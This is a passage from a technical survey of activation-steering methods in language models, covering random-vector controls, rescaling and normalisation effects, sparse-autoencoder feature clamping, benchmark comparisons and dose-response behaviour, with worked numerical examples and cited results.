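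Later work suggests that such mismatches are common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 features of Gemma-2-2B for which they had reliable descriptions of both the activating inputs and the promoted outputs. For 63.7% of the features, the inputs and outputs were different but related concepts, and for another 7% the researchers found no connection. One feature, for example, activates on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. The exact share depends on how different two concepts must be to count as distinct. A language model made that judgment, and the researchers reviewed it. By default they intervened on text that already activates the feature, so the mismatch isn't just a result of adding features to text that doesn't activate them.

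Adding a feature's vector at high strength can expose a mismatch between what activates the feature and what the feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that fires on "primary". Adding it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". The paper distinguishes features that mainly detect patterns in the input from features that mainly affect the next word, and finds that the second kind steers better. A failed steering test may therefore mean only that the feature mainly detects input patterns.

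Adding a vector can clearly improve a model's performance on a hard task for a trivial reason. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train vectors that raise a model's accuracy on maths problems. One vector, added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, closed over half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It mainly made the answer more likely to begin with "To", and appending "To" to the unedited model's prompt gave about 75% of the gain. The improvement does not by itself show that the vector is a "reasoning direction".

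### Random vectors of equal length

A long enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so researchers compare steering vectors with random ones of equal length. In a space with over a thousand dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given concept's direction. Adding it therefore moves the activation about as far as the steering vector does and suppresses other content about as much, but adds hardly any of the concept.

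A random vector is a more demanding control for addition than for projection-out, because an activation has almost no component along a random direction to remove. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how far projection-out reduces the separation between inputs with and without a concept. Projecting out concept directions reduced it by 66% on average, while projecting out random directions had only the tiny effect expected by chance. Vu and Nguyen's test with a random plane has the same weakness. Rotating activations in that plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models, but a random plane contains very little of an activation, so the rotation barely changes it.

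Turner and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector in GPT-2 XL. At a coefficient of 1, the random vectors had little visible effect on the text. At 10, the strength at which the anger vector works, they changed the text noticeably but left it about as coherent as before. This supports the claim that the anger comes from the vector's direction.

Across dozens of prompts, however, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. Turner and colleagues conclude that the anger vector's effects are more targeted. The result also means that the total change in the output is a poor measure for this comparison, because it would make the random vector seem more important than the anger vector. A useful comparison has to measure something specific to the concept, such as how angry the text is.

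Vectors of equal length can also differ in how much damage they do. Turner and colleagues made another vector from a string of random characters, and it disrupted the text at a length where a vector of random numbers had done little. Aparin and Gaintseva found a similar difference when they rotated the part of a steered activation that doesn't lie along the concept by 0.2 radians, keeping the activation's length and its cosine with the concept fixed. Perplexity rose by 15–21% when they rotated it in random directions and by 32–43% in the directions along which activations vary most, although they tried only two of each. Real steering vectors may well lie partly along these high-variance directions, so random vectors probably understate the damage a steering vector does for reasons unrelated to its concept. Controls that raise the prediction loss as much as the steering vector does would be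 stricter.

Random vectors can also shift the quantity under study. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from events that it labels "social". At one of the higher strengths, a random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this random direction, steering towards social events raised the measure by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24, so the choice of baseline determines which steering direction seems stronger. The paper used only one random direction and acknowledges that others might behave differently.

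*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* requires that a direction for Paris make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, that a direction for Tokyo do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. The Tokyo direction is a useful control alongside the random ones because it comes from real activations, so it is likely to disturb the model in much the same way as the Paris direction.

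These controls assume a fixed coefficient. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions and single neurons rarely steered a model successfully with a fixed coefficient, but could when the coefficient varied with the context. A varying coefficient carries information about the input, so successful steering no longer shows that the direction represents the concept.

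## Multiplying an activation

Researchers rescale the whole residual stream, the output $o$ of one component before it joins the stream, or only the part of the stream along a unit vector $v$. For a factor $c$, the three edits are

$$x' = cx, \qquad x' = x + c\,o, \qquad x' = x + (c-1)(x\cdot v)\,v.$$

In the middle formula, $x$ is the stream without the component. For an SAE feature, $f_i d_i$ replaces $(x \cdot v)v$. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the third edit, with $c = 2$, as vector scaling. Setting $c$ to 0 gives zero ablation or projection-out, so the single parameter $c$ covers removal, weakening and amplification.

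Rescaling along a direction is also equivalent to a change in the model's weights. If a component writes $Wh$ to the stream, replacing $W$ with $W + (c-1)vv^\top W$ multiplies the part it writes along $v$ by $c$. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five models this way. They note that this doesn't work for additive steering, because the added vector doesn't depend on the activation.

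### Silent features and existing differences

Rescaling leaves an inactive feature at zero, so it can't show what the feature would do if it were active. Glass and colleagues make this point about their own method, and one of their experiments illustrates it. When they amplified a direction for brief answers, the average answer length fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. But every test prompt already asked for a very brief summary, so the direction was probably active before the edit. The experiment shows that amplification strengthens the response to that request, but not whether it would shorten answers to prompts without a length instruction.

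Rescaling also multiplies the difference between two inputs' values, $z_1 - z_2$, by $c$. Adding a constant leaves this difference unchanged, and clamping both values to the same number makes it zero.

The choice of zero point matters as much when scaling along a direction as it does in projection-out. In the earlier example, projections centre on 5 without the concept and on 9 with it. Doubling the projections widens the gap between these centres but also shifts both, to 10 and 18. A typical input without the concept then has a higher projection than a typical unedited input with it. Rescaling around the concept-free average, $z' = 5 + c(z-5)$, keeps the concept-free centre at 5 and, with $c = 2$, moves the other to 13.

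In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) rescale individual entries of an activation, $x_i' = (1+\gamma_i)x_i$. Here $\gamma_i$ is positive if the entry is usually higher on examples of good answers than on matched bad ones, and negative if it is usually lower. They prefer rescaling because it adapts to each input and preserves the sign of the activation.

The drawback of preserving the sign is that multiplying by more than 1 moves a value away from zero, which may or may not be towards the concept. Suppose an entry averages −1 on good examples and −3 on bad ones. It is higher on the good ones, so $\gamma_i$ is positive, and the edit pushes a value of −2 further down, towards the bad examples.

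They also found that in one attention head of Llama 2 7B, editing some entries raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions and editing others lowered it. The unedited model scored 70.5%, the best edit of the whole head scored 73.7%, and an edit of one entry scored 74.5%. That entry was the best of 32 they tried, so part of its lead over the whole head may be luck. The mixture of helpful and harmful entries is the more useful finding, because rescaling a whole component can have little net effect even if parts of its output matter a lot.

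### What normalisation cancels

Since the next attention or MLP step reads a normalised copy of the stream, multiplying the whole stream by a positive factor $c$ leaves that step's output the same. If $N$ is the normalisation and $G$ is the step, the stream after the step changes from $x + G(N(x))$ to

$$cx + G(N(x)) = c\left(x + \tfrac{1}{c}\,G(N(x))\right).$$

The next normalisation cancels the $c$ outside the brackets but not the $1/c$ inside. From there on, the model computes what it would have if the step's output had been $c$ times smaller. The same applies to every later step, up to the final normalisation before the logits. Doubling the stream therefore halves the weight of everything later layers add, relative to what the stream contained at the time of the edit. The later layers' outputs also change, because their inputs do.

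For example, if the stream is $(4, 0)$ and the next step adds $(0, 4)$, the two contribute equally. Doubling the stream first gives $(8, 4)$, which normalises to the same vector as $(4, 2)$, as if the next step had added half as much. With a very large $c$, later layers hardly affect the result, so the model in effect computes its logits directly from the edited layer. With a very small $c$, the later outputs far outweigh the original content.

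Halving the stream at one token doesn't change the input to the next layer's attention heads. It makes the content already in the stream smaller relative to what later layers add. If the answer changes, the change comes from this shift in balance, so it isn't evidence that the next layer needed a stronger signal from that token.

Normalisation does not cancel the other two kinds of rescaling, because they change only part of the stream. When that part is large, though, normalisation makes amplifying it have less effect than removing it. Suppose the part along $v$ has length 3 and the rest has length 4, so the activation has length 5. After the activation is scaled to length one, the part along $v$ has length 0.6. Doubling that part before normalisation raises this to $6/\sqrt{52} = 0.83$, an increase of 0.23, while removing it lowers this by 0.6. If the part along $v$ is only a tenth of the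 activation's length, the two changes are almost equal in size, at +0.097 and −0.1.

### Learned scalars and learned vectors

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison of multiplication with addition in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. They trained two kinds of edit to switch a model between a right and a wrong answer. One multiplies the activation at each location (a layer, a token position and a place within the layer) by its own learned scalar, and the other adds a learned vector there.

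In the first of two tasks, the prompt makes a false claim, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then asks for the capital. The second is the name task described earlier. Training rewarded both kinds of edit for favouring the right answer at strength +1 and the wrong one at −1, leaving the probabilities of other words unchanged, and using few nonzero parameters.

Stoehr and colleagues conclude that scalars are about as effective as vectors. They trained many versions of both in GPT-2 small, weighting the three goals differently, and then compared the versions on two goals at a time, keeping those that no other version beat on both. Scalars made up about half of these best versions when the goals were switching the answer and leaving other words alone, and about 85% when the goals were switching the answer and using few parameters.

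The 85% figure depends heavily on how one counts parameters. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so for a 19-token prompt, one scalar per layer and token makes 912 parameters. One vector at each of the same locations makes 1,459,200, because each vector has 1,600 entries. Even a vector edit at a single location can use more parameters than all the scalars together. The result shows that scalars can switch the answer with far fewer parameters, but not that they do so at fewer locations.

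Vector edits clearly outperformed scalar edits in a separate test on the capitals task, where Stoehr and colleagues used the same training settings for both. They measured how far, in logits, the edits fell short of switching the answer, so zero is a perfect score. On new prompts, the shortfall was 1.57 for scalars and 0.12 for vectors. On prompts with different wording, it was 2.66 for scalars and 2.16 for vectors. These results also qualify the claim that the two kinds of edit are equally effective, although other settings might suit scalars better.

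Making each scalar depend on the activation reduced the shortfall on new prompts to 0.30. But the edit then includes a learned probe that determines which activations to strengthen, so some of the information that produces the right answer may come from the probe.

Training the vectors five times on the same prompt produced different directions each time, but the pattern of where they changed the activations' lengths was more stable. That pattern also resembled that of the scalars, which increased activations at the right answer's token and decreased them at the wrong one's. Since many directions work, the direction of a trained vector is poor evidence of how the model represents the answer. The locations where it changes lengths are better evidence, at least in that they depend less on the training run.

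Scalars also have an advantage for finding locations, because a scalar can only rescale what is already there, while a learned vector can write the answer into a place where the model had computed nothing relevant. Stoehr and colleagues also used importance scores from activation patching and attribution patching as scalars, without further training. These switched the answer on the original prompt and on one new prompt, which suggests that patching and scaling pick out similar locations.

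But normalisation makes some of the maps of locations harder to interpret, because their scalars multiply the whole residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, the scalars increased the stream at the right name's token around layers 15 to 20. Later attention heads read a normalised copy of the stream, so this reduces the weight of whatever later layers add at that token, without amplifying the name itself. A large scalar at layer 15 could therefore mean that layer 15 holds something useful, or that a later layer adds something harmful. Scalars on the outputs of attention and MLP steps, which the researchers used in GPT-2 small, don't have this ambiguity.

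### Zeroing against doubling

Multiplying a feature by 0 and multiplying it by 2 change the activation by the same amount in opposite directions, so to first order their effects should be equal and opposite. In an Anthropic research update from April 2024, Jack Lindsey tested both on SAE features from the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, Lindsey multiplied its value by 0 or 2 on a sample of inputs where it was active and measured the average increase in the model's loss.

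Lindsey compared the edits with several controls, mainly to test whether the model is especially sensitive to these features. One control was a random change to the activation, which Lindsey considered weak because such a change may fall mostly in directions that have little effect on the model. Lindsey intended a second control to be stricter, and also tried more structured changes, each the same size as the matching feature ablation. The preliminary results suggested that models respond to SAE features much more than chance would predict.

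According to the summary in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), ablating a feature affected performance significantly more than doubling it did. Weakening a feature affected the output almost as much as ablating it did.

One possible reason is the output measure. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the log-odds for "yes" are $z - 2$, and $z = 4$ on input A, where "yes" is correct. Zeroing lowers the log-odds by 4 and doubling raises them by 4, so the log-odds respond linearly. But zeroing raises the loss by 2.00, while doubling lowers it by only 0.12, because the model was already fairly confident. The KL divergence from the original prediction is also larger for zeroing (1.52) than for doubling (0.35). Measuring logits as well as loss would show how much of an imbalance comes from the output measure.

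Normalisation may be another reason, since it weakens the amplification of any feature that makes up a large part of the activation. It would matter less for the many features that make up only a small part.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved activations in GPT-2 small a set distance in various directions and measured the change in output as KL divergence, averaged over about 2 million tokens. Moving an activation towards another activation changed the output more than moving it the same distance along the difference between two unrelated activations. Only the first kind of move subtracts part of the original activation. They suggest that ablation may likewise have a larger effect than doubling because it removes something that was there.

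Some of this pattern could also come from normalisation. A step that shortens an activation can turn it further than a perpendicular step of the same length. For example, if the step is as long as the activation, a step at 90 degrees to the activation turns it by 45 degrees, while a step at 135 degrees turns it by 67.5 degrees.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAE features that were not active in the text, which they could do only by adding the feature's vector. Every SAE's features had a larger effect than directions drawn at random without regard to how activations vary. Some SAEs' features also had a larger effect than differences between realistic random activations, but others had a smaller one. This supports Lindsey's doubt about the simplest control. It doesn't contradict Lindsey's finding about active features, because adding an inactive feature is a different test from rescaling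 an active one.

### Amplification and addition in vision-language models

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on both images and text use what they learned from images when the input is only text. They computed a direction as the difference between a model's average representations of text and of images, then compared the effects of removing, amplifying and adding it. If the model uses this direction for spatial reasoning, removing it should harm spatial tasks more than logical ones.

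In Chameleon-7B, the stream was edited after each of the first eight layers. The spatial task (navigation) was to work out whether written directions lead back to the start, and the control task (logic) was to evaluate Boolean expressions. Each task had 150 questions. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from baselines of 37.3% on navigation and 35.3% on logic.

| Edit at each layer | Navigation | Logic |
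|---|---|---|
| Remove the projection | −22.0 | −2.0 |
| Multiply it by 1.3 | −15.3 | +0.7 |
| Multiply it by 1.5 | −30.7 | −14.0 |
| Multiply it by 2 | −37.3 | −35.3 |
| Add 0.3 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| Add 0.5 | −24.0 | −9.3 |

At a strength of 0.3, amplification harmed only navigation, while addition harmed navigation and logic equally. These strengths are not comparable, because amplification adds 30% of each token's own projection, while addition moves every token a fixed distance. A fairer test of selectivity compares edits that do equal damage to navigation. Adding 0.5 lowered scores by 24.0 points on navigation and 9.3 on logic. Interpolating linearly between the results for multiplying by 1.3 and by 1.5 gives a loss of about 7.6 points on logic for the same loss on navigation. With 150 questions, that difference is far too small to show that amplification is more selective.

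Amplification also compounds when researchers apply it at several layers, because the stream carries the enlarged projection into the next layer, where the edit enlarges it again. Unless the layers counteract this, multiplying by 1.3 at eight layers enlarges the original projection by a factor of about 8, and doubling enlarges it by a factor of 256. Doubling reduced accuracy to zero on both tasks, which have only two possible answers, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Glass and colleagues avoided this compounding by building the amplification into the weights, which enlarges each contribution only once. Even so, doubling the brevity direction throughout the model produced degenerate text, and they had to tune the factor for each layer.

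Removing the projection and amplifying it both harmed navigation in Chameleon, although the first-order formulas predict opposite effects. A researcher who had only amplified the direction might have concluded that it interferes with spatial reasoning, while one who had only removed it would have concluded that it helps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that amplifying the direction disrupts the model because the direction may carry broad information about how text and images differ.

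The contrast was larger in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the spatial task was to answer questions about coloured objects. At layer 8 alone, removing the projection lowered accuracy by 75.7 points from 82.2%. Amplifying the projection by 5–50%, or adding between 0.5 and 10 to it, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on either the spatial or control task. Zhang and colleagues propose that the model already uses the direction at or near full capacity, so increasing it makes no difference.

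The null result for addition is weak evidence for this, because the added amounts were probably small. From layer 6 onward in the Qwen3-VL models, the average text and image activations are at least 786 apart along the direction. If the addition strengths are plain distances, as the formula implies, the largest shift covers less than 2% of that gap.

The size of the change alone can't explain the null result for amplification, since enlarging the projection by 50% is half as large a change as removing it. But normalisation could produce this result even if there were no limit on how much the model can use. If the activation has a cosine of 0.95 with the direction, multiplying the projection by 1.5 turns the activation by only 6 degrees, compared with 72 degrees for removing it. Measuring that cosine at layer 8 would show whether this explanation is plausible.

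## Clamping a feature

Clamping a feature to a constant $k$ can activate it where it was inactive, which rescaling cannot do. Researchers mostly clamp SAE features, whose values they must first read from the activation.

### The algorithm

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the usual procedure, which they take from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The experimenter encodes the activation $x$, decodes the feature values into the reconstruction $\hat x = b + \sum_j f_j d_j$ and records the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$. The next step is to overwrite one value, $f_i$, with $k$, decode again and add the error back:

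$$x' = \Big(b + k\,d_i + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j d_j\Big) + \varepsilon.$$

The part in brackets equals $\hat x + (k - f_i)d_i$, and $\hat x + \varepsilon$ is the original activation, so

$$x' = x + (k - f_i)\,d_i.$$

Clamping a feature to $k$ adds a multiple of its decoder vector, and the multiple depends on the feature's current value. If the experimenter leaves out the reconstruction error, the edit also deletes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the output can change even when $k$ equals the feature's current value.

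In the example below, an autoencoder has two features with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no constant term. The experimenter clamps the first feature to 3.

| Step | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (4.2, 1.9, 0.5) | (0.1, 2.2, −0.3) |
| Encode | 4 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Reconstruction | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Error | (0.2, −0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.2, −0.3) |
| Overwrite the first value | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
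| Decode | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Add back the error | (3.2, 1.9, 0.5) | (3.1, 2.2, −0.3) |
| Change along the decoder vector | −1 | +3 |

The clamp weakens the feature on input A and strengthens it on input B. An experimenter who treats the clamp as "turning the feature on" will misread the result on A, and an average over both kinds of input mixes the effects of raising and lowering the feature. Replacing $f_i$ with the larger of $f_i$ and $k$ avoids both problems because it never lowers the feature.

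With some autoencoders, a small change in the model's activation can also cause a large change in the size of the edit. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, a feature is zero when the encoder's raw output is below a threshold and equals that output otherwise. With a threshold of 2, a raw output of 1.9 becomes 0 and one of 2.1 stays at 2.1. Clamping the feature to 3 then adds 3 units in the first case and 0.9 in the second, although the two activations may be almost identical.

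Sign flips can occur only when $k$ is below the feature's highest natural value. If that value is $M$ and the experimenter clamps the feature to $10M$, the edit adds between $9M$ and $10M$ on every input, so the clamp is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector.

### Clamps in Claude models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic team also clamped features of Claude 3 Sonnet other than the one for code errors. When they clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

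Clamping a feature that fires on the names of functions that add numbers gave a more precise result. When prompted for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2, the unedited model answered 2. With the feature clamped to five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

The team had interpreted these features from text that activates them, then clamped them on prompts where they were inactive. The interpretations correctly predicted behaviour in this new situation, which supports them. The paper calls the results compelling evidence that the interpretations match how the model uses the features. But clamps this far above the maximum, like additive steering, mainly show that the features can control behaviour. There is some separate evidence that the model uses the addition feature, which was among the ten features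 with the highest attribution scores when the unedited model processed code involving addition.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a different edit to test proposed mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller research model. They usually multiplied a feature's value by −1, which changes the activation twice as much as zeroing the feature does. They sometimes call this clamping too, although the new value varies with the old one. In Haiku, they reversed the features for a final digit of 6 while the model computed 36 + 59. The answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, and they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

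Ameisen and colleagues chose negative factors because setting features to zero often changed the output too little. This is likely because several features share a role. When the smaller model completed the acronym "DAG", three separate features responded to the word "Digital" and supported the same next step. A group of six features promoted answers starting with D, but only one feature promoted A as the second letter. Multiplying that feature by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. The researchers attribute this partly to the number of features in each group and partly to the single feature's indirect route to the output. The strength needed can therefore depend on how many of the relevant features the edit covers.

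### Clamping compared with addition

Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025 as a benchmark for steering methods. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

On this benchmark, clamping SAE features scored worse on average than adding the same decoder vectors, although the gap was smaller in the larger model. Restricting clamping to increases in activation made no significant difference, so sign flips are unlikely to explain the lower scores. This is expected if the clamp values were mostly above the activations the features reach naturally, because clamping would then rarely subtract the decoder vector.

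Another possible reason is that steered text starts to mention the concept, which itself activates the feature. Addition then adds to the feature's own value, while clamping holds the total at $k$. If the feature's own value is 20, adding 100 gives 120 and clamping to 100 gives 100. But a higher $k$ would largely make up for this difference, so it can't fully explain a gap between well-tuned edits.

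Jørgensen and Hansen obtained much better scores with clamps. They chose features in Gemma-2-9B by matching the posts that activate them to the tags that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They also tuned each feature's clamp value separately, between 100 and 575, whereas they say Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. For several forums, the clamped features scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting the model to include the concept still worked better.

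When they clamped 100 randomly chosen features and judged them by their existing labels, the scores were about as low as those Wu and colleagues had reported. A low score for SAE steering can therefore come from poor features or labels as much as from the edit. Simpler labels explain only part of the improvement. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, but the gap between clamping and prompting in how well answers included the concept mostly closed. The baselines were prompting and trained methods, so the result doesn't show whether adding the same features' vectors would have worked even better.

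Screening the features for their effect on the output improved the scores only modestly. Features chosen just by which posts activate them already steered towards their labels. This is surprising because the text that activates a feature often differs from the text it promotes, as with the month feature that makes a model write years. The result may be partly due to broad tags such as "baseball", since both kinds of text can easily fall under the same tag.

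### Predicting side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition over clamping to avoid sign flips. To test whether a feature's side effects can be predicted before steering with it, Duan added the decoder vector of each of 300 features, at a strength of 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages in each of four models. For each feature, the passages included some that activate it strongly and some that don't activate it at all.

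Duan measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the change in logits on each passage and the mean change over all passages. Sign flips would distort this measure. Suppose each unit increase in a feature's activation changes the logits by the same vector $u$. In the example above, clamping to 3 changes the logits by $-u$ on A and $+3u$ on B, for a mean of $+u$. The cosines are −1 and +1, so the stability is 0 even though the feature has the same effect per unit on both inputs. Duan also reports a version with absolute cosines, which would give 1.

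The second measure, collateral spread, is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the change in logits. Duan trained a simple regression to predict both measures from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how much a feature's decoder vector overlaps with others, how often the feature fires alongside others and how strongly it affects the logits directly. Across the four models, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with signed stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features changed.

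Duan then used the predictions to pick "clean" and "messy" groups from features not used to fit the regression, and steered with them on new passages. The table shows the results for the main predictors in each model, using the absolute version of stability.

| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral: clean | Collateral: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
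| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The clean group was significantly better on both measures in GPT-2, only on stability in Pythia, and only on collateral in Gemma and Llama. The best single predictor of how many later features changed also differed between models, so a rule of thumb from one model may fail in another. In GPT-2 the best predictor was overlap between decoder vectors (correlation 0.47), and in Llama it was the direct effect on the logits (correlation 0.46).

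The low stability in Gemma and Llama is the more important result for choosing an edit. Adding the same vector changed the logits in quite different directions on different passages, so avoiding sign flips does not make a feature's effect consistent. Duan did not measure how much worse a clamp would have been.

### What a clamp does not hold fixed

A clamp sets the value of one feature in the autoencoder's encoding of an activation, but encoding the edited activation again may not even return that value. An inactive feature has a value of 0, but its pre-activation can be well below zero. If the pre-activation is −2 and each added unit of the decoder vector raises it by 1, clamping the feature to 3 adds three units and raises the pre-activation only to 1.

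Clamping a feature also changes the readings of other features whose encoder vectors overlap with its decoder vector $d_i$. If one unit of $d_i$ raises another feature's raw reading by 0.2, a clamp that adds 100 units raises it by 20. Other features can also still carry similar information after the clamp. For example, clamping one of the three "Digital" features to zero would leave the other two mostly unaffected if their encoder vectors overlap little with its decoder vector.

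Information can also bypass the clamp through the reconstruction error. In the worked example, A and B have the same two feature values after the edit, but their third entries are still 0.5 and −0.3. A later layer that reads the third entry can still respond differently to the two inputs. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the error could account for up to 35% of the variance in the activations.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma-2-2B, suggests that models use information in the error. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". Replacing the error with its value from a matched prompt that needed the other form made that form more likely, so the error must contain something specific to the prompt. Removing the errors from the residual stream also did a lot of damage,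 but this is weaker evidence because later layers may handle the unusual reconstructions badly.

A wider autoencoder won't necessarily close this route. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites an earlier finding that reconstruction error falls as autoencoders get wider but levels off above zero.

Later layers can use what remains to rebuild the information the clamp removed. If the experimenter clamps only the last token, attention heads can copy the information from earlier tokens. Clamping every token at a layer prevents this, so anything later layers rebuild must come from the reconstruction error or from other features. Researchers reported in 2026 that a behaviour can return while the targeted features stay clamped.

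Some experiments deliberately prevent part of the model's response to an edit. Ameisen and colleagues usually calculated the edited MLP outputs in advance, held them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and froze attention patterns at their unedited values. The MLP layers in that range couldn't react to the edit, though later ones could. This suits their aim of checking specific links between features, but it can hide compensation that would occur in an ordinary run. On 20 prompts, the effects of ablating features on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted influences. They note that such predictions could fail, for example, if initially inactive components correct for the change.

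If a clamp has no effect, training a new probe on the clamped activations would show whether the concept is still readable. The same test works after projection-out. In the example, such a probe could separate A from B using only the third entry.

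## How the effect changes with the strength of the edit

A clamp or an added vector that does nothing at one strength may have a large effect at twice that strength. Suppose that the later layer of the toy example still computes $\max(0, z-1)$ but can't output more than 3, and that the model writes gibberish once $z$ passes 20. On input B, where $z = 0$, adding 1 has no effect, adding 2 raises the reading by 1, adding 4 or 8 raises it by 3, and adding 25 produces gibberish. Experimenters who each tried only one strength could report that the model doesn't use the feature, that it responds weakly or strongly to it, or that the feature is harmful.

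### Reading a dose-response curve

The dose-response curve for this example has a flat start, a threshold where the effect begins, a slope, a ceiling and a collapse. Real curves may lack some of these parts. A ceiling can mean that later layers have stopped responding to stronger edits, or only that the measure has reached its limit, as a probability does near 1. After the collapse, the output depends little on the prompt, so measurements there reflect damage to the model more than the effect of the feature.

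The choice of measure can also make the effect curve start flat. The KL divergence from the unedited prediction grows with the square of the edit's size when the edit is small, so its curve starts flat even if the logits respond linearly. A probability near zero also barely moves at first while its logit rises steadily. Logits and distances between activations don't have this problem, so a flat start in one of them is better evidence that the network itself is insensitive to small edits.

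### Plateaus and stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found such flat starts by gradually replacing one prompt's activation with another's. They took the activations after the first layer, $A$ and $B$, at the last token of two prompts, and ran the first prompt with $A + t(B - A)$ in place of $A$, for 50 values of $t$ from 0 to 1. At $t = 1$, the edit is a full resample ablation. They measured how far the last layer's activation moved from its unedited value.

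In Qwen2-0.5B, one pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", with one ending in "very" and the other in "in". For this pair, the output changed little near either end of the range and jumped in between. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the residual stream contains stable regions where the output changes little, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. The flat part around an ordinary activation is also called an activation plateau.

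In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and after more training, while the response was nearly linear in untrained models. The researchers saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma. The jump was smoother when they edited Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 instead of layer 1, so plateaus may matter less for the middle-layer edits common in steering.

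### Concept directions and mixtures

If plateaus suppress noise while letting features through, a model should leave its plateau more easily along a feature's direction than along a mixture of two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations without changing their length:

$$x' = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\; \lVert x\rVert\, u,$$

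where $u$ is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to $x$, scaled to length one. They edited the last token after layer 2 and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The breakout angle is the smallest $\theta$ at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive one.

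They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions, $\cos\varphi\,u_1 + \sin\varphi\,u_2$, and fitted an exponent $p$ to the breakout angles:

$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the breakout angles for the pure directions. With $p = 2$, mixtures break out as easily as pure directions, after adjusting for the difference between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. With $p$ above 2, mixtures need a larger rotation. The exponent measures how mixtures compare with pure directions, not how steep the dose-response curve is.

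| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of averages for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE decoder vectors | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Found by searching for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Principal components of activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Averaged differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

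The concept directions covered gender, sentiment, natural and programming languages, and other concepts, and their median exponent was 2.30. Exponents above 2 also appeared in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. When the researchers gradually turned the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to about 2. The averaged differences between random pairs are the most convincing control, because they vary in the same way as real activations and lack only a shared concept.

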